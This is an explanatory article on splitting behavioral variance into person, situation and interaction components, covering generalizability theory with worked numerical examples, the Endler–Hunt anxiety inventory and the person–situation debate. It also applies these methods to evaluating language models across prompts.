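# Partitioning behavioral variance into person, situation and interaction components, in people and in language models

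## How behavior is split into person, situation and interaction

Partitioning behavioral variance means measuring how much of the variation in what people do comes from differences between persons, how much from differences between situations, and how much from persons responding differently to the same situations. Psychologists began measuring these components in the 1960s, mostly for traits such as anxiety. Since 2025, researchers have run the same analysis on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, treating models as the persons and prompts as the situations. People now routinely call a model sycophantic, cautious or left-leaning, and it is not obvious what such a description implies about how the model will behave.

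Two students rate their anxiety from 0 to 10. The first gives 8 before an exam and 2 at a party, and the second gives 2 before an exam and 8 at a party. Each student averages 5, and so does each situation, but a friend of the two students could probably have predicted all four ratings. All the variation here is interaction, meaning what a particular person does in a particular situation beyond what the person's average and the situation's average would predict.

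Psychologists argued for a long time over whether such cases are typical. Trait psychologists held that people carry broad dispositions, such as honesty or dominance, from one situation to the next. They expected a stable rank order, so that the more dominant of two people at work is also the more dominant at home, but as Krahé points out in *Personality and Social Psychology*, even they did not think that people act the same way everywhere. Situationists thought that behavior follows the situation, and they attributed differences between people within one situation mostly to measurement error. They could cite Hartshorne and May, who in 1928 gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, steal and lie, and found correlations of at most 0.312 between different measures of dishonesty. In 1968 Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* extended the criticism to personality research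 in general, and Mischel (2009) recalls that the "person versus the situation debate" broke out within a year.

The debate over persons and situations was about percentages almost from the start. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reports that situationists relied on the finding that correlations between a personality measure and actual behavior seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Squaring such a correlation gives the percentage of variance that the measure accounts for, here 9% or 16%. The rest can't all be credited to the situation, because it also includes the interaction and error, and a single correlation cannot separate them. The chapter also reports that Funder and Ozer, in 1983, converted the results of classic experiments on situational pressure into correlations and got similar values, around 0.40. To find a percentage for each source, a researcher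 has to observe several people in several situations and split the variance directly, as Endler and Hunt did for anxiety in the late 1960s.

### The equation and its terms

The split rests on one equation:

> score = grand mean + person + situation + interaction + residual

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. The person term is one person's average over all situations minus the grand mean, and the situation term is one situation's average over all persons minus the grand mean. These two terms are called the main effects. The interaction is a person's typical score in a situation minus the sum of the grand mean and the two main effects. For the first student before an exam, that sum is 5 + 0 + 0 and the rating is 8, so the interaction is 3, assuming that 8 is the student's typical rating in that situation. The residual is a single observation minus that person's typical score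 in that situation. It may differ from zero because the person slept badly or ticked the wrong box, for example.

The variance of each term after the grand mean is called a variance component. If the terms are independent, the components add up to the total variance of a single score. A variance share is one component divided by that total. Researchers differ in what they include in the total, which can make the same component look large or small, so reports of a variance share should always specify what the total includes.

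Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, wrote the same equation for language models, with the model in place of the person and the prompt, along with everything else in the model's input, in place of the situation. In their study, 12 models answered 10 prompts 100 times each. The residual was resampling variance, the variation among one model's answers to the same prompt. It exists because a language model produces text by drawing from a probability distribution. Haase and colleagues note that a little of it remains even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely word, because of how graphics chips divide up the computation.

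Repeated observations are cleaner with models than with people. A person who fills in the same questionnaire a week later remembers the first time and has had other experiences since. A model starts each fresh conversation from the same state, provided that the company running it has not changed it. The residual can still include more than resampling variation. If a human or another model grades the answers, the residual also includes the grader's inconsistency, unless the researcher deliberately varies the grader.

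A facet is a condition of measurement that the researcher varies in this way, such as prompts, wordings, judges or occasions. Each facet adds its own main effect and interactions. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan works through an example in which persons write essays on several prompts and several raters grade every essay, which gives seven components. Generalizability theory is a method for estimating such components and using them to judge how far a score holds beyond the conditions the researcher sampled.

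Interactions are the hardest of the terms to picture, so an invented example may help. Two models answer two prompts, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how much it flatters the user. The numbers in brackets are the scores predicted from the grand mean and main effects alone.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 (6.5) | 2 (3.5) | 5 |
| Model B | 4 (5.5) | 4 (2.5) | 4 |
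| Prompt's average | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Model A scores 4 points higher than model B for flattery on the first prompt and 2 points lower on the second, so it flatters more by 1 point on average. Without an interaction, it would lead by 1 point on both prompts. A tester who used only the second prompt would conclude that model B flatters more.

Model B scores 4 on both prompts, so its score did not respond to the change of prompt. Its interaction effects are still −1.5 and +1.5, as large as model A's, because the average score changed by three points between prompts while model B's stayed the same. A large interaction component therefore does not mean that every model (or every person) adapts to the situation. Krahé makes a related point about people. If two out of four people change their behavior sharply between situations and the other two hardly change, the rank order shifts and the correlation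 drops, but it would be wrong to call all four inconsistent.

An interaction does not always reverse the order of the models. If model B had scored 1 on the second prompt, model A would have led on both prompts, by 4 points and by 1, and there would still have been an interaction, though a smaller one. Brennan interprets the interaction component as the extent to which the ranking of persons differs from prompt to prompt, but only as an approximation.

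### Which designs can separate the terms

In a crossed design, every person meets every situation, or every model answers every prompt. In a nested design, each person gets their own situations. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives the example of raters who judged teachers on tasks unique to each teacher. A teacher with a high score may have had easy tasks, or tasks that suited that teacher in particular. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the data, so the situation and interaction components cannot be separated. Comparing language models using logs of real conversations would have the same problem, because the users of one model do not send the same prompts as the users of another.

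Repeated samples are always nested within each combination of model and prompt, even when models and prompts are crossed. Model A's third answer to a prompt has no connection with model B's third answer to it. The NCME slides give a human example from the TOEFL, a test of English, in which different raters scored each combination of examinee and writing task. This kind of nesting does not prevent the researcher from estimating the interaction component, because there are still several observations of every model on every prompt.

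When each cell (one model paired with one prompt) has only one observation, the interaction cannot be separated from the residual, because a single answer does not show how much that answer would have varied on a second try. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from the Stanford AIMS Lab, explains this with items that a model gets either right or wrong. A model that answers an item correctly once may have a particular strength on that item or may have made a lucky guess, and the score is 1 in both cases. Only repeated observations in each cell can separate the two. Much of the older work on people had one rating per cell, or close to it, which is one reason to read its interaction percentages with care.

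Researchers sometimes merge the interaction with the residual on purpose, by leaving the interaction out of the equation. *Measure what Matters* (2025) split the variance of responses to situational judgment tests, in which AI systems playing different personas chose what to do in short scenarios. Personas accounted for 3.75% of the variance and scenarios for 38.93%. The other 57% went into the residual, which includes any tendency of personas to respond differently to different scenarios, because the analysis had no term for it. The 3.75% is only the main effect of persona, so the paper presents it as a lower bound on how much the personas matter.

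A facet can also be random or fixed, depending on what the researcher wants to conclude. It is random when its conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed when they are the only ones of interest. Ten prompts that stand for all the ways users might ask for medical advice form a random facet. If a company's product only ever sends the model the same ten prompts, the facet is fixed. Brennan insists that the investigator decides which conditions belong to the larger set, and that another investigator may reasonably decide differently.

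Studies of language models differ in which factors they treat as random and which as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items, prompt variants and repeated runs as random, but the model and the temperature as fixed. Its prompt variants have to measure the same thing, so the task, the inserted content and the answer format stay constant across them. Haase and colleagues also treated the models as random when they computed shares of variance. This yields a variance component for models, but it is hard to say what population a dozen released models would be a random sample of.

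The size of the situation component also depends on which situations the researcher picks. Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi (1981), in *The appropriateness of using the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness*, objected that the inventory's situations had not been chosen at random and that the choice influenced the results. A researcher who tests language models on very different prompts will find a large prompt component, while one who tests the same models on ten paraphrases of a single question will probably find a small one.

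### A worked example

Suppose 5 models answer 10 prompts, with 4 samples per cell, which makes 200 scored answers. An analysis of variance gives four mean squares: 27 for models, 47 for prompts, 7 for the interaction and 1 for the residual. To calculate the mean square for models, the analyst averages each model's 40 scores, squares each average's distance from the grand mean, adds up the five results, multiplies by 40 and divides by 4 (the number of models minus one). The analyst calculates the other mean squares in a similar way.

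The mean square for models includes variance from the interaction and the residual as well as from real differences between models. Even if the five models had the same long-run averages, their averages here would differ somewhat because of which prompts were sampled and which answers each model happened to produce. Theory gives the expected contribution of each source to the mean square, so the variance components can be estimated by subtraction. The table assumes that models and prompts are both random.

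| Source | Mean square | Expected content of the mean square | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | residual + 4 × interaction + 40 × models | (27 − 7) / 40 = 0.5 | 10% |
| Prompts | 47 | residual + 4 × interaction + 20 × prompts | (47 − 7) / 20 = 2.0 | 40% |
| Interaction | 7 | residual + 4 × interaction | (7 − 1) / 4 = 1.5 | 30% |
| Residual | 1 | residual | 1.0 | 20% |

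The multipliers are the numbers of answers per cell (4), per model (40) and per prompt (20). The components sum to 5.0, the variance of a single answer by a randomly chosen model to a randomly chosen prompt. Dividing each component by 5.0 gives its share of the variance.

With the residual excluded from the total, the same data yield 12.5% for models, 50% for prompts and 37.5% for the interaction. Both sets of percentages are correct, but the first describes variance in single answers and the second describes variance in the models' average behavior in each cell.

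Simpler designs would merge some of the components in this example. With one sample per cell, the interaction and the residual would merge into a component of 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, and an analyst who labeled it "interaction" would report 50% of the variance instead of the true 30%. If each model had its own ten prompts, the prompt and interaction components would merge into 3.5. If all five models answered only a single prompt, however many times, the variance between models would be about 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, four times the real main effect, because each model's general tendency could not be separated from its reaction to that prompt. The NCME slides call this last difficulty the "problem of one".

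The estimate of 0.5 for the model component is rough because it rests on only five models. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, and taking the interaction mean square of 7 as exact, a 95% interval for the component runs from about 0.07 to 5.4. The data are therefore consistent with models that hardly differ, or with models that differ more than the prompts seem to. Subtraction can even produce a negative estimate, when the mean square for models falls below the one for the interaction. Because a variance cannot be negative, analysts usually set such estimates to zero.

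Mixed-effects software, such as the lmer function in R, estimates the same components by restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed scores most probable after the overall average is removed. According to the NCME slides, the methods usually give very similar results unless a component's estimate is negative.

### Two coefficients

Variance components describe single answers, but claims about a model usually rest on an average of several answers. Generalizability theory has two coefficients for how far that average can be trusted. One is for comparisons, such as saying that model A flatters users more than model B does, and the other is for absolute scores, such as a flattery score of 7 out of 10 for model A.

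The generalizability coefficient is for the comparison. It is the expected reliability of differences between models when each model's score is an average over *p* prompts with *s* samples per prompt. Writing V for a variance component:

> generalizability coefficient = V(models) / [ V(models) + V(interaction)/*p* + V(residual)/(*p* × *s*) ]

The prompt component is missing from the formula. In a crossed design a prompt that draws flattery out of every model raises all their scores together, so it cannot change which model is ahead or by how much. It does change the level, however, and so it enters the dependability coefficient, which is for statements about absolute scores:

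> dependability coefficient = V(models) / [ V(models) + V(prompts)/*p* + V(interaction)/*p* + V(residual)/(*p* × *s*) ]

For one prompt and one sample, the worked example gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.17 and a dependability coefficient of 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.10. If a tester scored each model on one answer to one prompt, and a colleague did the same with another prompt from the same pool, their scores should correlate at about 0.17, which is too low to rank the models reliably. Averaging over more prompts raises both coefficients.

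With one prompt and one sample, the dependability coefficient equals the models' share of total variance, which is 10% in the example. This has led to some confusion over names. Stanford AIMS Lab first uses "generalizability coefficient" for the share of total variance, with prompt differences counted in the total, and later uses it for the formula that leaves them out. Brennan uses the name only for the formula that leaves them out and calls the other coefficient an index of dependability. The two coefficients are equal in a nested design, where each model has its own prompts, because an easy set of prompts then helps one model and not the others. Both would be 0.10 in the example.

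A questionnaire can be highly reliable even when differences between persons explain little of the variance in single responses. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) begins with a questionnaire that had a reliability of 0.95, although persons accounted for only 5% of the variance in single responses. The reliability is high because it describes scores that pool many responses, which cancels out most of what is peculiar to each item.

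Whether prompts count as random or fixed matters at least as much as how many there are. If the prompts are fixed, a model's particular reaction to them is part of what the tester wants to know, so its variance moves from the error terms into the numerator of the generalizability coefficient. In Brennan's essay example, with three prompts and two raters, this raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The effect is much larger in the example of the five models, because the interaction variance is three times the variance of the main effect of models. For one fixed prompt and one sample, the coefficient is (0.5 + 1.5) / (0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0) = 0.67, compared with 0.17 when the prompt stands for other prompts. A tester could truthfully report either number from the same 200 answers, but 0.67 applies only to differences between the models on that one prompt.

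## The anxiety questionnaire of Endler and Hunt

Most of the early percentages in the debate over persons and situations came from one questionnaire. Norman Endler, J. McVicker Hunt and Rosenstein published the S-R Inventory of Anxiousness in 1962, with "S-R" standing for stimulus and response. It describes 11 situations and asks about the same 14 reactions to each, so every respondent gives 154 ratings. Van Mechelen and Kiers (1999), in *Individual Differences in Anxiety Responses to Stressful Situations*, list all of them from a Dutch translation, which they gave to 140 first-year psychology students in Leuven. In English, one item looks roughly like this:

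> You are getting up to give a speech before a large group.
>
> Heart beats faster: 1 (not at all) 2 3 4 5 (much faster)

The respondent rates 13 more reactions to the speech and then moves to the next situation. The other situations include meeting a new date, crawling along a mountain ledge, sailing on a rough sea, being alone in the woods at night and taking an important exam. Endler and Hunt called the reactions modes of response. Some are bodily, such as a dry mouth, nausea or loose bowels, and others are feelings or impulses, such as wanting to avoid the situation. Three are positive, such as enjoying the challenge, and their scales are reversed so that 5 is always the most anxious answer.

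Every person rates every mode of response in every situation, which makes this a three-way design. The two-way equation had one interaction, and this one has three:

> rating = grand mean + person + situation + response + person × situation + person × response + situation × response + residual

A student who is terrified of heights and reports every symptom on the mountain ledge contributes to the person × situation interaction. A student whose mouth goes dry in all 11 situations, but who has few other symptoms, contributes to the person × response interaction. If the ledge makes nearly everyone freeze and the exam makes nearly everyone need the toilet, that contributes to the situation × response interaction, which doesn't involve differences between people.

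The residual also includes the three-way interaction, because each student rates each combination only once. Gillette (1972), in *A Factor Analytic Study of Anxiety Inducing Situations*, reports that in 1968 Endler and Hunt tried to separate this interaction from error by giving the inventory twice to nine samples. The three-way interaction accounted for 0 to 11% of the variance and error for 10 to 47%. Endler and Hunt attributed the large error to students who were bored and resentful about filling in the same form again.

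### From mean squares to variance components

The first respondents were introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois and Pennsylvania State University. The 1962 paper compared sources of variance by their mean squares, and the results appeared to strongly favor situationism. The mean square for situations was almost 4 times that for persons in the Illinois sample and more than 12 times in the Penn State sample. For modes of response, it was over 7 times that for persons in Illinois and 40 times at Penn State. All the interactions together seemed to contribute only 3.5% and 2.4%.

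Endler and Hunt corrected this themselves in 1966. As Gillette explains, they estimated the variance components instead, because the mean squares also contained variance from interactions and error. Mean squares also depend on how many ratings go into each average. In the Leuven data, each situation's average comes from 1,960 ratings (140 students times 14 modes of response), and each student's comes from 154.

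The first two columns of numbers below come from Van Mechelen and Kiers. The other two give the mean squares that those components would produce if persons, situations and modes of response were all random.

| Source | Variance component | Share of total variance | Expected mean square | Share of summed mean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.22 | 9.9% | 40 | 3.1% |
| Situations | 0.17 | 7.7% | 367 | 28.4% |
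| Modes of response | 0.53 | 23.9% | 848 | 65.6% |
| Person × situation | 0.25 | 11.1% | 4.2 | 0.3% |
| Person × response | 0.19 | 8.6% | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| Situation × response | 0.21 | 9.5% | 30 | 2.3% |
| Residual | 0.65 | 29.2% | 0.65 | 0.1% |

Situations look nine times as important as persons when compared by mean squares, but slightly less important than persons when compared by variance components. The interactions' share rises from about 3% by mean squares to 29% by components. Doubling the number of students would roughly double the mean square for situations and leave the mean square for persons unchanged, so the ratio that impressed readers in 1962 partly reflected the sample size.

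In the 1966 re-analysis, which added a sample from a Canadian university, situations and persons now contributed about equally. Modes of response contributed four or five times as much as situations, and two to five times as much as persons. Gillette puts the person × situation interaction at roughly 10% of the variance, person × response at 11% and situation × response at 8%. If persons accounted for 5%, the figure critics later focused on, situations also accounted for about 5% and modes of response for 20 to 25%. Subtracting these and the interactions leaves about 36 to 41% for the residual.

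In 1969 Endler and Hunt reported on 22 samples of males and 21 of females, from junior high school pupils to adults, using six forms of the inventory. The proportions were generally similar to the earlier ones, and the two-way interactions together still exceeded persons and situations combined. That comparison slightly favors the interactions, because there are three of them and one does not involve differences between persons. In the 1966 figures, the person × situation interaction alone roughly equals persons and situations combined. The shares also varied with the population. For example, modes of response accounted for more of the variance in older respondents, and persons and situations accounted for more in respondents of higher social class.

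Endler and Hunt also built a hostility inventory in the same format, and in 1968 they compared its proportions of variance with those for anxiousness. The results were broadly similar. Neither persons nor situations explained much alone, but their interaction explained a substantial part. The pattern was therefore not peculiar to anxiety, although it could still have been peculiar to questionnaires of this kind.

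### A reliability of 0.95 and a person share of 5%

Readers took the 5% as bad news for trait psychology. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* calls it and the inventory's reliability of 0.95 a "strange combination of results". Pooling 154 ratings accounts for most of the gap, as the generalizability coefficient shows once it has a term for each interaction that involves persons:

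> V(persons) / [ V(persons) + V(person × situation)/11 + V(person × response)/14 + V(residual)/154 ]

With rounded shares of variance in line with the 1966 results (5% for persons, 10% and 11% for the two interactions, and 36% for the residual), the coefficient for the average of 154 ratings is 5 / (5 + 0.91 + 0.79 + 0.23) = 0.72, which is fairly good for comparing two students. For a single rating it is 5 / (5 + 10 + 11 + 36) = 0.08, so one rating is almost useless for that purpose.

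The figure of 0.72 is the expected correlation between students' scores on this inventory and their scores on another with 11 new situations and 14 new modes of response. If the situations and modes are fixed, the students' particular reactions to them count as real differences, and the coefficient is (5 + 0.91 + 0.79) / 6.93 = 0.97. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability statistic for questionnaires, falls between the two. It is based on the correlations among all 154 items, and some items correlate because they share a situation or a mode of response, which raises alpha above 0.72. With the rounded shares, alpha is 0.95.

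A reliability of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence for a broad trait of anxiousness than it looks, because some of it comes from fear of the particular situations in the questionnaire, such as being on a ledge or giving a speech.

### What belongs in the total

Besides reconciling the two numbers, the critique distinguishes the inventory as a test from the inventory as an experimental design. It argues that the total used to evaluate the persons' share should exclude variance from situations and modes of response, and that including this variance produced the 5%.

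The argument is persuasive for modes of response. Their main effect means that people report a racing heart more often than loose bowels, which no trait psychologist had denied. A researcher could enlarge this component by adding rarer symptoms. This would shrink the persons' share even though nobody had become less anxious or more alike. Van Mechelen and Kiers also point out that the labels on the response scales are not comparable, so it is unclear what it means for one reaction to average a point more than another. Before looking for patterns in their data, they subtracted the average rating of each combination of situation and response, which removes exactly the variance that all persons share.

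However, changing the total raises the persons' share less than the critique suggests. Removing situations, modes of response and the interaction between them leaves 62% of the original total, and the persons' share rises from 5% to 8%. In the Leuven data it rises from 10% to 17%. Both shares are still small because most of what remains is interaction and residual.

Asking about fewer modes of response would have made a bigger difference. If Endler and Hunt had asked about only one reaction, such as perspiring, a student who perspires in every situation would have been a high scorer, and nobody could have separated the person × response interaction from the main effect of persons. On the rounded 1966 shares, persons would then have accounted for (5 + 11) / 75, or 21%, of the variance on average over the 14 possible one-reaction questionnaires, and situations for (5 + 8) / 75, or 17%. The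 increase from 5% to 21% for persons, with no change in the students, suggests that Kameoka and Tanaka-Matsumi were right to object that the inventory does not clearly distinguish persons from modes of response. A tendency to perspire whenever one is anxious is consistent across situations, and a trait psychologist could reasonably call it a trait.

The case for leaving out situations is weaker, because a comparison of whether persons or situations matter more has to include both. The right total depends on the question. The total from the dependability coefficient, which gives 5%, is right for measuring how much knowing the person helps predict a single rating. The total from the generalizability coefficient, which gives 8%, is right for ranking students who all answered the same item.

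The choice of total does not affect the ratio of one component to another. On the rounded 1966 figures, the person × situation component was about twice the persons component. Endler and Hunt's claim that the interaction is larger than the effect of persons therefore withstands this part of the critique, at least for their questionnaire. In Leuven the interaction was only slightly larger, at 0.25 against 0.22 for persons.

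### Situations chosen by hand

Endler, Hunt and Rosenstein admitted in 1962 that there was "no strong defense" for their choice of situations. They had used intuition to pick a mixture of social and nonsocial situations, ranging from innocuous to quite threatening, that most first- and second-year students would know directly or at second hand. They also chose the modes of response themselves. An analyst can treat the situations and modes of response as random factors, but they are still not samples from any larger population.

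The best evidence that the choice of situations affects the size of the situation component comes from Endler and Hunt's own work. In the 1969 study they deliberately added less threatening situations to see how much that component would grow. Gillette reports that in the 1962 data, situations accounted for at most 5.1% of the variance among males and at most 9.7% among females. With the wider range of situations, the median was 10.7% for males and 13.1% for females.

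A later questionnaire, the *S-R Inventory of General Trait Anxiousness*, took this approach further, with four broad classes of situation that included physical danger and daily routines. *Some attributes of an S-R inventory* (1981) confirmed that danger provoked the most anxiety and routines the least, and concluded that the inventory "maximises the variance in anxiety due to the situation". Maximising this variance may be sensible when designing a test for anxiety in different settings, but it is a poor way to find out how much situations matter in ordinary life, where people presumably spend more time on daily routines than in physical danger.

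In 1969 Endler and Hunt partly answered this objection by drawing the situations at random from a master list of 200. The interactions were still larger than persons and situations combined, so the result probably did not depend on the original 11 situations. But they and their colleagues had written the master list, so the choice of situations still relied on intuition. They took the modes of response from a list of 16 and said they could not think of any others.

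Gillette tried to get around this by starting from an empirically derived list of 35 situations, which 89 college students rated for anxiety. Factor analysis, which groups situations whose ratings rise and fall together, produced five groups. Three were interpersonal situations, possible failure at a task and, less clearly, physical danger. These resembled the two main groups that Endler, Hunt and Rosenstein had found, threats to status or goals and inanimate danger. The other two involved anticipation and, more doubtfully, authority figures. The original inventory therefore seems to have covered the main kinds of situation that make students anxious, though perhaps not all of them. But the variance shares also depend on how often each kind appears, and Gillette's results don't show how often each should. If most of the situations had been speeches and interviews, students who fear heights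 would have had fewer chances to stand out, and the person × situation component would probably have been smaller.

### Ratings of imagined situations

The students who filled in the inventory were not in the situations it described, such as being on a mountain ledge. Their ratings express what they believed about their own reactions, in some cases to situations they knew only from stories. Someone who has never sailed on a rough sea may still have a firm view of how frightened they would be.

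Some of the 1962 results support this objection. The Illinois students also took other tests, including the Palmar-Sweat Index, which measures sweating on the palm. According to Gillette, a factor analysis of the seven instruments put self-reported anxiety and physiological anxiety on separate factors, so a rating of 4 for "perspire" can't safely be treated as a measurement of perspiration. In the Penn State sample, one of the two factors was acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of what they describe. If that habit affects ratings on this inventory, it raises a student's scores in every situation and inflates the persons component.

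Defenders of self-ratings replied that observed behavior is not automatically better evidence. Krahé cites Olweus, who noted in 1980 that most studies using behavioral tests never examined whether those tests gave the same result twice. If they didn't, the tests' unreliability could explain their low correlations with questionnaires. Funder argued that no source of data can be assumed superior and that each has to be checked against the others. This is a fair defense of questionnaires in general, but it also means that the inventory's percentages need to be checked against something other than another questionnaire.

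Some evidence from outside the inventory supports its division of situations into kinds. In 1955 Basowitz and colleagues interviewed, tested and took physiological measurements from men training to be paratroopers. According to Gillette, they separated "shame anxiety", the fear of failing the course, from "harm anxiety", the fear of injury. Shame anxiety was particularly high before training began, and harm anxiety rose during training. This distinction is close to the one between threats to status and physical danger. But the two kinds of anxiety were correlated, and Basowitz and colleagues suspected that the trainees might have experienced a single state of distress. They also didn't report variance shares. Estimating those requires observing the same people in several real situations, as some of the studies that Bowers collected in 1973 did.

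## Bowers's eleven studies and the interactionist position

In 1973 the psychologist Kenneth Bowers published a critique of situationism that drew on variance shares from eleven studies. Those shares became standard evidence for interactionism, the view that behavior depends on how persons and situations combine, and that neither explains much alone. Bowers conceded that behavior is more specific to situations than trait theorists acknowledged. But he argued that situations are also more specific to persons than most psychologists recognized, because people partly choose, create and interpret the situations they are in.

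Bowers took his percentages from eleven studies, all published since 1959, that had followed the same people through several situations. Some, including Endler and Hunt's, used self-ratings, and others used observers' records of what people did. The averages usually quoted from the review are about 13% of the variance for persons, 10% for situations and 21% for the interaction. Some studies supplied more than one comparison, and by the usual count the interaction was larger than either main effect in 14 of 18 comparisons and larger than their sum in 8.

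These averages leave about 56% of the variance for error and everything else. The 21% average for the interaction is probably too high. Krahé's *Situation Cognition and Coherence in Personality* cites a 1983 critique by Furnham and Jaspars, who found that studies of persons in situations typically confounded the interaction with error. If this confounding raised the interaction from a true 10% to 60% in two of the 18 comparisons, it would raise the average by more than 5 points.

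### Boys and patients observed in real settings

The studies of observed behavior matter most here because they don't rely on students' ratings of how they would react to imagined situations, such as being on a mountain ledge. Harold Raush and colleagues studied six highly aggressive boys in residential treatment. Observers recorded how each boy behaved toward other people in six everyday settings, including meals and games, and repeated the observations about a year and a half later. The interaction between boy and setting accounted for more of the variation in behavior than either the boys or the settings did alone.

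This shows that a large interaction can also occur outside questionnaires, but six boys are too few to estimate how much of the variance is due to persons. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects, a mean square for persons based on six people has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6 times its observed value. The boys were also in treatment for similar problems. A group that included some placid children would presumably have differed more in average hostility, which would have made the persons component larger.

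Rudolf Moos observed psychiatric patients in different parts of a hospital's daily routine, such as therapy sessions and meals. He also gave them questionnaires about their reactions to the settings, so he could compare the sources of variance in their reports and in their observed behavior. Both sides of the debate used his work. Bowers counted it as evidence for interactions, while *Social Ecology* lists Moos among the researchers who corroborated Mischel's criticism of traits, along with Ellsworth and colleagues, who had found that patients' behavior in the hospital did not predict their behavior in the community. These readings are compatible because a large interaction means that behavior in one setting is a poor guide to behavior in another, as Mischel had claimed. The two sides disagreed about whether to call the unpredictable part an effect of the situation or of the person.

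Observers introduce errors of their own, and Furnham and Jaspars noted that researchers rarely included them as a factor in the analysis. If one nurse watches the patients at lunch and a stricter nurse watches them in group therapy, the difference between the nurses will look like a difference between lunch and therapy. If the second nurse also has a low opinion of one patient, that bias will look like an interaction between person and situation.

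### Smaller percentages in 102 studies

Sarason, Smith and Diener found much less support for interactionism in 1975. They analyzed 102 studies using omega squared, an estimate of the share of total variance due to one effect in an analysis of variance. According to Krahé, persons and situations accounted for roughly equal and generally small percentages of the variance, and the interaction accounted for less than either.

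Most of the disagreement with Bowers probably comes from differences in what counted as a person effect. In a typical personality experiment, the researcher sorts participants by a test score, such as high or low anxiety, and exposes them to different conditions. The person effect is the difference between the two groups, and the interaction is how much that difference changes between conditions. If two highly anxious participants react in opposite ways to the same condition, the analysis counts this as error. In the studies that suited Bowers's analysis, each individual was a separate level of the person factor, so any lasting peculiarity of an individual could count toward the person effect.

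A questionnaire can miss most of the variance due to persons and their interaction with situations. Suppose that persons account for 13% of the variance and the interaction for 21%, as in Bowers's averages. An experimenter uses a questionnaire that correlates 0.5 with people's average behavior, which is better than most, and 0.3 with their individual reactions to the conditions. It captures 25% of the 13%, or about 3% of the total variance, and 9% of the 21%, or about 2%. The remaining 29% goes into the error term. The experimenter would report a small effect of personality and an even smaller interaction, although persons and the interaction actually account for 34% of the variance.

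Bowers's averages measure how much individuals differ in their responses to situations, for whatever reason, while Sarason and colleagues' measure how much of that difference a researcher can attribute to a named personality variable. Sarason and colleagues' averages are therefore more useful to someone who wants to predict behavior from a test score alone. Krahé adds that the 102 studies varied widely in how meaningful their person and situation variables were to the behavior studied, so some of the low percentages may just reflect poor choices of variables.

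The low percentage for situations is harder to explain away. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, summarizes Bowers's complaint that experimenters adjust their conditions until the manipulation works and then cite the result as proof that situations control behavior. This practice should have inflated the situation effects, yet they were about as small as the person effects. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, situationists conclude that situations are more important because there is a low limit on how well personality predicts behavior. Sarason and colleagues' results suggest that this inference is mistaken.

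### What Endler and Magnusson claimed

Endler, a co-author of the anxiety inventory, and the Swedish psychologist David Magnusson turned interactionism into a general program. They edited a volume of readings on it in 1976 and the next year summarized the position in four claims, which Krahé quotes. They claimed that behavior results from continuous feedback between individuals and the situations they encounter, and that the individual is an intentional, active agent in this process. They also claimed that the essential causes on the person's side are cognitive and motivational, and that the important cause on the situation's side is what the situation means to the person.

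Endler and Magnusson were describing how behavior comes about, and none of these claims mentions percentages of variance. They expected people to be coherent, which is a weaker requirement than consistency. A person is coherent if their behavior changes in a pattern that is characteristic of them and therefore predictable, even if they don't behave the same way everywhere or keep the same rank relative to other people. For example, a man who talks freely among friends and goes silent whenever his boss walks in is coherent, even though anyone who predicted his behavior at work from how much he talks with friends would be misled.

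Magnusson reviewed correlational studies in 1976 and found consistency between similar situations but not between dissimilar ones, which he took as support for coherence. Krahé objects that low correlations between situations do not reveal any pattern, since random behavior would also produce them. The researchers had also usually decided for themselves which situations were similar, although in the theory the participants' own view of the situation is decisive.

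Some later studies did ask the participants. In 1978 Magnusson and Ekehammar gave 39 people descriptions of twelve stressful situations. The participants rated how similar each pair of situations was and how strongly they would experience each of twelve reactions in every situation. If perceived meaning governs behavior, people should react similarly to situations they see as similar. Most of the correlations within individuals had the expected sign (67 to 85%, depending on the index), but they averaged only 0.11 to 0.17. Magnusson and Ekehammar considered the theory confirmed, which seems too strong a conclusion from such small correlations. When Champagne and Pervin tested the same idea in 1987 with situations from each participant's own life, the average correlation rose to 0.36. The theory predicts this increase, but a correlation of 0.36 still leaves most of the variation in reactions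 unexplained.

### Statistical interaction and reciprocal influence

Interactionists used "interaction" to mean two different things. The interaction in a variance table is a statistical interaction, which treats the person and the situation as separate causes that act on behavior in one direction. Endler and Magnusson's first claim is about reciprocal influence, in which a person's behavior also changes the situation and the person's own state, and these then affect what the person does next. Krahé also calls the two kinds "mechanistic" and "dynamic", and Schneider describes a scheme by Pervin and Lewis with five kinds, including additive interaction, which by definition involves no statistical interaction.

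Reciprocal influence can be strong even when the statistical interaction is zero. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each talk to one stranger at a party and another at a staff meeting. Ann's friendliness is 2 plus half the stranger's, and Ben's is 1 plus half the stranger's. Each stranger's friendliness is a starting level, 2 at the party and 0 at the meeting, plus the friendliness they receive. Everyone eventually settles at a stable level. The numbers in brackets show how friendly Ann and Ben would have been if the strangers had stayed at their starting levels.

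| | Party | Staff meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Ben | 4 (2) | 2 (1) |

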